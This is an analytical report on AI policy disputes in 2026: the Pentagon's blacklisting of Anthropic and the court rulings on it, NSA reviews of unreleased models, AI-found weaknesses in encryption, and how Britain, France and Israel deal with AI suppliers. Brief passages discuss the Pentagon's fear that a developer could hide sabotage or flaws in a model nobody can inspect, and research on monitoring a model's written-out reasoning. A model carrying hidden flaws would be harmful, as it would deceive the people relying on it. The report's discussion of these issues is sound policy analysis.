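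Officials can often correct procedural mistakes. The appeals court had let Hesai's label stand while the Pentagon reconsidered it. Lin gave the Pentagon no such chance, because she thought Anthropic's conduct did not meet the 2011 law's definition of a risk.

### What makes a supplier an "adversary"

Michael had argued that Anthropic wanted "an operational veto" over the military, and that this was enough to make it a supply chain risk. Lin disagreed, reasoning that Congress was worried about secret acts such as hiding malicious code in a product, while Anthropic had been arguing openly about a contract. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary "whenever it asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

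The government's lawyers then argued that a company this hostile might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin accepted that courts should defer heavily to the Pentagon's predictions, but she found no facts to support this one. She also thought the official reasons were a pretext. Michael had written them one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and was still trying to sign a contract with Anthropic two days later.

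Lin's distinction between open refusal and secret sabotage is persuasive, because a company that meant to tamper with its models would have done better to accept Hegseth's terms and keep quiet.

The legality of Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic was easier to decide. His lawyers conceded he had no legal power to impose it and asked Lin to assume he had not meant it. She noted that he had never withdrawn it and that the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly declining to sign new contracts with companies that disobeyed.

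Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had no power under the Constitution or any statute to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin found that the company had mentioned some purchasing laws only in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his authority. She still blocked agencies from carrying out the order, because it was retaliation and gave Anthropic no hearing. A president with a better reason and a fairer procedure might therefore be able to give a similar order.

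### The appeals court in Washington

The Washington judges had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while they reviewed it. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) calls the legal questions "novel and difficult" and leaves them open. The judges mainly compared the harm each side would suffer while waiting for a decision.

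The judges saw the stakes for Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They cited Amodei's assurance to customers that the "vast majority" would be unaffected, and his remark to staff that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes". They did not want to make the Pentagon, which was fighting a war, prolong its dealings with "an unwanted vendor".

They may have overstated that burden. Lin's injunction had not required the Pentagon to use Claude, and they could have written theirs the same way. But suspending the designation would have let companies such as Palantir keep Claude in products they supplied to the military unless the Pentagon changed each contract, which would have been slow in wartime.

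The three judges were divided at the hearing on 19 May. Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth, and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government reported. Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, was highly critical of Hegseth's decision.

Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny, a news site, they held that it had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems was a risk covered by the 2018 law. They based this on the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic for new versions of Claude. They also held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 law or the Constitution, because balancing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary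 of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Henderson dissented. According to the same summary, she argued that Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a risk. That was the majority's position, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

### Where the courts really disagree

The rulings differ partly because the courts applied different laws. Katsas and Rao did not need to decide whether Anthropic was an adversary, because the phrase "any person" in their statute includes a loyal American company. They also did not rule on Trump's order or the ban on contractors, the most extreme measures, which probably made Lin more suspicious of the rest. The designation they reviewed had always left contractors free to use Claude for other customers, as the D.C. Circuit noted in April.

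But the courts were reviewing findings that Hegseth made on the same day and justified largely with the same memorandum. Lin saw no "articulable basis" for expecting sabotage, while the majority in Washington thought the fear was reasonable. The wording of the 2018 law does not explain this disagreement, because it lets the Pentagon suspect more people but still requires a reason to suspect them.

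The two courts also disagree about the Constitution. Lin found illegal retaliation and an unfair procedure, and the majority found neither. The choice of law cannot settle that disagreement, because Congress cannot authorise what the First Amendment forbids. The Washington court's ruling on notice is also awkward given its decision in favour of Hesai five weeks earlier. The day after the Hesai ruling, Anthropic sent the judges a new decision, presumably that ruling.

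The two courts treated the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic differently. Katsas and Rao reasoned that because nobody can fully inspect a model, the Pentagon has a good reason to exclude a developer it no longer trusts. Lin looked at why the Pentagon had stopped trusting Anthropic, and thought it was mostly because of the company's public criticism.

Katsas and Rao's reasoning would apply to any frontier lab, because nobody can fully inspect the other labs' models either. A defence secretary could exclude almost any of them by saying he no longer trusted it. Under Lin's approach, by contrast, if a developer did hide a flaw in a model, the Pentagon might not have evidence of it until it had done damage.

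Lin answered that the Pentagon can simply stop buying from a company it distrusts. This works well for direct contracts but less well for Claude, which reached the Pentagon largely through other companies. She cited a rule that restricts subcontracts with debarred suppliers, but the Pentagon had not debarred Anthropic by the usual process. It would have had to do that or negotiate with each contractor.

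### Outside support for the two sides

Nearly everyone who filed a friend-of-the-court brief in Washington supported Anthropic, though this apparently did not sway the court's majority. Its supporters included 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, the former defence secretary Leon Panetta, Catholic theologians and a teachers' union. The American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute also supported it. The docket lists only one brief for the Pentagon, by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump.

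Trade associations made the most practical case, telling Lin that their members did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude. They described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", and feared that the government could do the same to any supplier without findings or a fair process. This argument is about the whole industry, so it does not depend on whether Anthropic was right about autonomous weapons.

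Several legal writers thought the Pentagon had chosen the wrong tool. Lawfare argued that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". Just Security argued that courts would have strong reasons to defer if the Pentagon had merely decided that Claude was unsuitable for sensitive military work, but that punishing a company for public advocacy was different.

The best argument for the Pentagon came from Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and that judges may review claims about national security. But he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that commanders face when an important supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That uncertainty is a good reason to refuse Anthropic's terms, but a weaker reason to call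 the company a potential saboteur, since the Pentagon knew exactly which uses Anthropic would not allow.

### What happened to Claude and to Anthropic

In the first week of March the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, or by early September. The order also applied to contractors' work for the Pentagon. Lin's injunction did not protect Anthropic from the order, because the designation under the 2018 law remained in force. By June most of the Pentagon's AI workflows had moved to other models, although the NSA was still experimenting with Mythos in August.

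Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted it, worried about the government's actions. One partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company by then.

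Her judgment removed most of that threat outside the Pentagon. She found that eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had broken the law when they stopped using Anthropic's products. She ruled for five others, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because the evidence did not show that they had made final decisions. None of these agencies has to buy Claude again.

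Both rulings could still change. After the August judgment, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the Washington court to rehear its case, preferably before all the court's active judges. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

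The case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the split between the judges and the conflict with Lin's ruling make a rehearing more plausible.

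### What a supplier can safely do

A supplier can criticise the government with some confidence that Lin's judgment will protect it from responses as crude as February's, such as a government-wide ban or a boycott. It has much less protection if the Pentagon makes no public threats and describes the criticism as a loss of trust. In their April order, the Washington judges cited Amodei's leaked comment to staff that the Pentagon's statements were "straight up lies" as a sign of how far relations had deteriorated. A careful company lawyer would now tell executives to say very little during a negotiation, even internally.

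Neither court held that a supplier may not propose limits, or that the Pentagon must accept them. A supplier is at risk when it insists on limits while keeping some influence over the product. Every lab that supplies new versions of its model has such influence, and OpenAI would have more than Anthropic because it planned to run its own safeguards. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon protects it for now, but the majority's reasoning could also apply to OpenAI if the two fell out.

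A lab can also refuse to sell. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether he could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude on his terms. A lab that refuses can still lose its business with the Pentagon's contractors as well as with the Pentagon. CCIA, a technology trade group, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors are now less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

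The Washington ruling will probably matter more to other labs than Lin's. Her judgment binds the agencies in her case, but other judges do not have to follow it. Every challenge to a designation under the 2018 law goes to the appeals court in Washington, where the majority's reading will apply unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. A defence secretary who wanted to exclude another difficult lab would have good reason to use the 2018 law and to avoid posting about the dispute on social media.

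## September to December 2026: intelligence agencies, unreleased models and encryption

On 25 September the Pentagon won its case against Anthropic in Washington, having argued that it could not trust the company. Since the summer, Anthropic had reportedly been telling the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, about its models' progress on the mathematics behind encryption. OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google were giving the agency similar reports. These conversations stayed secret until around the end of November, while the labs and the administration argued publicly about how fast AI should advance.

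### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, President Trump announced a federal task force on AI called the "Super Intelligence Force", after his preferred name for the technology. He chose Jay Clayton to lead it. As director of national intelligence, Clayton oversees the country's intelligence agencies, including the NSA. According to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson was to co-lead the force.

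The other members include Vice-President JD Vance, Pete Hegseth, Scott Bessent and David Sacks. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hegseth and Michael had blacklisted Anthropic, while Bessent had urged banks to test its Mythos model, so the administration's disagreement over the company continued inside the force.

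Trump gave the force 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It must also coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

None of these tasks involves testing a model or deciding whether a company may release it. The week before, Trump had hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord. As ABC News described it, the companies would effectively police themselves under the accord.

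### What the NSA does with unreleased models

Part of the NSA's role is public. In August, Defense One reported that the agency was holding extensive discussions with leading developers and taking a key part in the voluntary testing that Trump's June executive order set up.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article, makes the arrangement sound much less voluntary. VandeHei wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He added that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the system to "a secret regulatory regime".

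He gave no source for this, not even an anonymous official, and did not name the models or explain what power the administration had used. "Rejected" could mean that an agency declined to buy a model, as happens in ordinary purchasing. It could also mean that a lab agreed to delay a release after the NSA found a problem, as a voluntary test allows. If officials forbade a release, they went well beyond the June order. "Pulled back" may partly refer to the public export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June.

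Axios has senior sources in both the government and the labs, so its account deserves some weight, but it is weak evidence that the NSA can veto a model.

VandeHei approved of the NSA's involvement, arguing that no other federal agency has the skill to test the best models by attacking them. But the government had spent the year treating one lab as an enemy, and if the NSA is secretly holding back models, outsiders cannot check whether it holds every lab to the same standard.

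### A weakness in the mathematics

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers have to prove their identities and agree on a secret key, even though someone may be listening. They do this with mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. RSA, one of the most widely used systems, relies on the difficulty of reversing multiplication. A computer can multiply two huge prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects bitcoin and much else, relies on a different hard problem.

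Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the weaknesses they found "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed" (Anthropic, 2026). This probably means that their models found a shortcut that makes some problem easier than cryptographers had believed. If the shortcut cuts the work from a billion years to a million, attackers still can't use it, but if it cuts the work to a week, they can.

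The flaws that Mythos found in browsers were mostly programmers' mistakes, which other programmers can correct. But a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption system requires everyone who uses the system to replace it or, if the weakness is small enough, to use much larger numbers.

The companies did not say which systems were affected. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, wrote that his company had received a briefing. He advised people to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" was affected, according to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). His advice is a strong hint, though he may have been deliberately vague, since those two families cover most of what needs replacing anyway.

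Neither company appears to have broken any encryption that people rely on today. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard form of RSA. VandeHei wrote that the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The findings also do not affect the "post-quantum" standards that NIST has published. Cryptographers designed these to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could quickly solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic curves. The new standards use different mathematics, so switching to them also protects against the labs' discoveries.

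Separate research made this harder to follow. At the end of November, Anthropic published papers on lattice problems, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. The cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) explained in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, published in Newsweek, that one paper described a method that could in theory solve some of these problems. The method needs a quantum computer, and a panel of cryptographers found that it does not break the standards. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the secret weaknesses were unrelated to these papers.

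Still, the government was telling everyone to move to new encryption systems just after an AI model had found an attack on some mathematically related ones. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concluded that organisations should judge their readiness by how easily they can swap one algorithm for another, rather than trust any single one.

### Private reports and a request to stop

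According to VandeHei, at least three companies told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI later said they had reported the weaknesses they found "promptly". They are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check that claim.

Several news organisations reported that the NSA then asked the labs to stop. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises The New York Times' account of 3 December. The agency wanted both companies to halt the research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. It had made the request weeks earlier, before rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher.

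Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google had also practically stopped its cryptography research in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The Information had already reported OpenAI's pause. VandeHei was less sure that every lab had complied.

All these accounts rest on anonymous sources. They are probably right about the main point, because different newsrooms reported it and none of the companies denied it. The scope of the pause is much less certain. Anthropic published new results on lattices at the end of November, which would be odd if it had stopped all work on cryptography in October. It may have finished the research earlier, or the NSA may have cared mainly about encryption systems now in use.

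Sam Altman came closest to confirming this on a podcast on 6 December, when he called encryption a "special case" and a "huge national security issue". He said that "who sees what when" was a decision the government "correctly has decided they get to make".

### The warning of 2 December

On 2 December the NSA advised everyone who owns, runs or supplies the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use, and that these, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, were "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The NSA's timetable for the switch already included a deadline of 1 January.

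The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies issued a calmer statement saying they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) noted that Reuters could not reconcile the two accounts.

They are compatible if the danger lies in the future. The NSA pointed out that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. This matters little for a card payment made today, because the card will have expired by 2035, but it matters a great deal to an intelligence agency whose messages name informants. The agency therefore has to replace its encryption years before anyone can break it.

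The warning came sooner than even the labs had expected, according to VandeHei, but they welcomed it. Late that night Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and five other technology companies urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption "as soon as possible". British officials confirmed that the discovery existed and said it posed no immediate threat. The price of bitcoin fell sharply.

Three days later, in a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that the discoveries were theirs. They said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also brought their switch to post-quantum encryption forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. The White House reposted the statement alongside one from Clayton,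 who called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential".

### Clearances and a first look

The day after this show of unity, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much stricter rules for AI research on cryptography. According to its two sources, people in the industry might need a government security clearance for sensitive work. Labs might have to limit how well their customers could use models to look for weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA might see any important code-breaking result first. The agency had shared its proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not find out whether the NSA meant them as formal requirements or who would enforce them.

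Constantin (2026) pointed out in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that governments often require clearances for their secret work but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The rules would be the toughest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and eventually gave up.

The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", but was helping AI companies defend themselves against foreign spies "actively targeting" their technology and people. It said this help would let the companies develop technology "at full speed with confidence", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

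This denial is narrower than it sounds, because an agency could ask three labs to stop one line of mathematical research and still believe it was not slowing technology in general. In the passages that The Straits Times quotes, the NSA neither denied asking for a pause nor mentioned the proposed rules.

### What each side wanted

The labs and the NSA agreed on much. Both wanted the public to hear about the weaknesses in an orderly way, with advice on what to do, before criminals learned the details, and both wanted to keep the methods from China. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA had warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale, and the labs had strong commercial reasons to want this stopped. The labs also use the same encryption as everyone else, so an attack that leaked would threaten their own secrets.

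The proposed rules would also change who controls the research. Companies that find a weakness normally decide who works on it, and cryptographers build their careers on publishing attacks. One of Reuters' sources warned that under the rules, a foreign mathematician at an American lab might make a discovery and then lose the right to read it. AI companies employ many such people and would have to seek exemptions or move the work to American staff. According to the same report, researchers were already frustrated by the pause, which had set Anthropic back nearly two months.

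The NSA might also want a first look so it could use a weakness to break foreign codes until the rest of the world switched. There is no evidence that it plans to do this, and in this case it told everyone to switch within months. But a foreign customer of an American lab could reasonably worry about it.

The labs criticised the pause only indirectly. They called testing their models' cryptographic abilities "best practice" and said that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They then cited an article that the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had published the day before.

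### Goldwasser's case for more research

Goldwasser, an MIT professor and co-founder of the encryption company Duality Technologies, won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptography gets stronger when people test it. Nobody has been able to prove that the problem behind RSA is hard. People trust RSA because mathematicians have attacked it for decades and failed, so a ban on attacking a system also removes the main reason to trust it.

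Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. She also thought the recent findings did not show that current encryption was failing. She concluded that organisations should prepare faster and build defences they can adapt, according to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026).

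Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, objected to the controls, telling Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He predicted that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) found that large technology companies and independent experts also thought the controls would harm national security.

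The NSA's best reply is that the labs' findings might be stolen. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China would steal the research, and there would be nothing to steal if the labs did not produce the results. Even a temporary delay would also give organizations some more time to change their encryption. The labs need until 2027 to change theirs, and hospitals and power companies will presumably take much longer.

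A case from the 1970s supports both sides. IBM researchers discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it quiet after discussions with the NSA. It stayed secret for about 15 years, long enough to be useful, until academics rediscovered and published it around 1990.

Such a secret would probably not last nearly as long now. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that any lab with a good enough model could do the same. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. China has less computing power, which could matter if turning a weakness into a working attack takes an enormous amount of it. Even so, Goldwasser and Soghoian seem to have the stronger argument about a long pause. A short pause to let the NSA prepare its warning and the labs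 improve their security is easier to defend.

### The dispute over pace

Altman called encryption a special case, but the labs' leaders had been asking for much more general rules since the summer. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which models do much of the work of building their successors. If each model speeds up work on the next, people may have too little time to check whether each one is safe.

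Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him, although they run competing companies and Musk and Altman had been feuding for years. Trump responded later that month with the voluntary accord, followed by Clayton's task force. He wanted the task force to ensure "that America continues to lead the World".

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out what Amodei wanted Congress to do. Frontier labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. When a lab developed a much stronger model, it might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

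The proposals went far beyond Trump's June order, which is voluntary and concerns only hacking. They would also make the government responsible for judging how labs train their models, which the labs now do for themselves.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. He had made the same accusation against Anthropic a year earlier. The accusation is partly plausible, because large labs can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than start-ups can, and Anthropic would benefit if rules kept new competitors out.

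But the waiting period would hold back the leading labs most, since they are building the much stronger models. Sacks's charge also concerns Amodei's motives, and a company can profit from a rule that the public needs. A better objection is that if China really is 90 days behind, a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of the American lead, and labs would have to wait again after every big advance. The employees who signed the July letter had anticipated this by asking for an international effort, which American law alone cannot create.

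The labs were therefore asking for the government to have the power to block dangerous training while resisting its attempt to control their cryptography research. These positions are less inconsistent than they look, because Amodei wanted Congress to set public rules for every frontier lab. The NSA reportedly made its request in private, and no law or published standard specified when the pause would end.

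The administration took almost the opposite position. It preferred voluntary arrangements in public and, if the reports are right, privately told the labs to stop research that frightened it. Private requests are quick and do not alert foreign governments to what the labs have found, but they depend on the labs' cooperation. That was easy to get on encryption because almost nobody wants criminals to read bank transfers. There was no comparable agreement on how quickly to build the next model, and Sacks and Michael both belong to the force that has to advise Trump on that question by February.

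## Britain, France, Israel and China

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was partly about American politics. Trump officials resented the company's Biden-era hires, and the president attacked it as left-wing. If American politics explained all of it, governments in countries with different politics should have better relations with their AI suppliers. Britain and Israel depend heavily on American companies, France is trying to depend on them less, and Chinese companies operate under a ruling party that punishes open opposition.

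### Britain's voluntary access

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023, under the name AI Safety Institute. It tests models before release, as CAISI does in the United States. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way, but no law requires companies to show it anything.

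The government has instead signed legally non-binding memoranda with the labs. It announced the first, with Anthropic, in February 2025, when it also renamed the institute. Computer Weekly reported that the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not address bias or freedom of speech. OpenAI signed a memorandum that July and Google DeepMind another in December.

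These documents cover commercial matters as well as safety testing. Anthropic's covers ways of using Claude in public services, as DIGIT reported, and OpenAI's covers possible investment in British data centres. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* promises British scientists priority access to the company's scientific models, alongside closer work with the institute. A government that wants investment and software from a lab has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Nobody has shown that this incentive has softened a test result, but a regulator with legal powers would be less exposed to it.

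The labs also benefit, because the institute's specialists look for ways around a model's safeguards, and the developer can then repair them. The institute and Google DeepMind share data and publish together under a separate research agreement, according to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. They also study how to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which Google DeepMind (2025) hopes will help people understand how models reach their answers. Both sides want to know this, so they share a goal in this research.

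The institute is a civilian body with close links to the intelligence agencies. In 2023, when it was a task force, its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, and in October 2026 the two bodies and the Cabinet Office issued a set of measures against AI risks. A lab that shares a model with the institute should therefore expect some of the findings to reach British intelligence, even if the lab has never signed a contract with a spy agency.

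### Seventeen days without new models

In April 2026 the institute's evaluation of Mythos impressed other governments. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, wanted to work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. She said that nobody should see this as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States.

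By early September, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British until American agencies had reviewed them. The labs had just launched several models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

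An American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. The official said that the developers were American and that reviewing each new frontier model first "has been our policy". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) also quotes Anthropic's announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations and that the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access.

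The official's reason is understandable, since a model that finds flaws in American networks is dangerous if anyone else has it. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and the institute exists partly to find out how exposed they are. The claim about existing policy is harder to accept, because the institute had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release. Perhaps American agencies had always tested models first, but had previously finished early enough for the British to test them before release too.

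On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Anthropic's models had been inaccessible for more than a month, counting from the release of Mythos 5.1.

The labs had no evident quarrel with the institute and apparently withheld the models because their own government asked. Anthropic did so within weeks of winning a case against that government in a California court. Although it had been willing to challenge a blacklisting, it may not have wanted another dispute over which ally saw a model first, especially after the June export restrictions.

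### What a British law could change

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed legal powers in November. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or stop its release. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee that a company will report an incident, or act when the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than the company does.

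Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) reports that ministers had already announced some changes to legislation in October. Pressure for further changes grew after the warnings about encryption. On 4 December the chair of Parliament's technology committee called for urgent regulation, according to Politics Home's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026).

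A law would help most against a lab that preferred not to cooperate, because Britain could bar the lab from selling a model there until the institute had tested it. A law would do much less in a repeat of September. Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, and if Washington ordered a lab to withhold a model, the lab would probably delay its British release, leaving Britain without the test or the model.

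### France and Mistral

Mistral AI, a French lab founded in Paris in 2023, makes language models and lets people download many of them. In March 2025 it signed a protocol with AMIAD, the AI agency of the French Ministry of the Armed Forces. The ministry announced the protocol at an event where the minister also launched a programme to develop robots that operate in packs.

A three-year framework agreement with Mistral followed in December 2025. It covers the armed forces and several public bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, according to Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. The ministry wants to use the models to analyse data, help with staff work and speed up operational decisions. Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (2026) reported that the ministry can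 run them on its own premises or in a private cloud. On a closed system, Mistral presumably could not see or stop a particular use, just as Anthropic cannot with Claude Gov.

The collaboration has since moved closer to weapons. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) lists robotics and embedded systems (software that runs inside a device) among the research subjects and gives France's "technological independence" as an aim.

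That aim looked wiser after June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. No American official can switch off a Mistral model on a French military computer. But France is still far from independent. Mistral relies on Nvidia's chips and has American investors, and the ministry chose the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise to build its classified supercomputer with the French operator Orange. France also has to accept models less capable than the best American ones.

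A domestic supplier protects France from a foreign government's decisions, but it does not settle who decides how soldiers use the model. Neither side has published the contract, so outsiders do not know whether Mistral kept any right to refuse particular uses. There has been no public dispute, which may mean that the company and the ministry agree, or only that the ministry has not yet asked for anything Mistral dislikes.

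### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Israel's best-documented dispute with a supplier was about surveillance, which was also part of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The unit's unofficial slogan was "a million calls an hour", according to Calcalist. SC Media, citing the Associated Press, reported that the military had also used Azure to translate communications and to support AI systems linked to airstrikes in Gaza.

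Microsoft's terms of service prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. The company had looked into its Israeli military business that spring and reported no evidence of a breach. After the Guardian article, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a new review (Microsoft, 2025).

The reviewers examined contracts, accounts and internal messages, but not the recordings. They found that the defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services supported parts of the article. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the ministry.

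A cloud company can learn something about a customer's conduct from its billing records, without reading the customer's data. Microsoft had those records all along, but it learned what to look for only when sources inside Israeli intelligence talked to journalists. A supplier whose model runs on someone else's classified network doesn't have even the billing records.

The practical effect was probably small. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the decision would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Manila Bulletin's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that the military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and that Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the surveillance from moving to one of them. The company also kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel. The Business &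 Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* cites the Guardian's sources as saying that the unit planned to move its recordings to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the military commented.

Microsoft enforced a rule against mass surveillance on the Israeli military in wartime and kept most of its business with it. Israeli officials did not publicly retaliate as Hegseth did against Anthropic. They had less reason to, since Microsoft withdrew one set of services that the military could replace, while Anthropic had the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Israel also cannot easily do without American technology companies, whereas the Pentagon could hope to replace one American lab with another.

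### The Nimbus contract

Israel had tried to prevent such withdrawals in 2021, when Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a government cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion. A finance ministry lawyer said at the time that the terms would not let the companies shut down services under pressure from a boycott.

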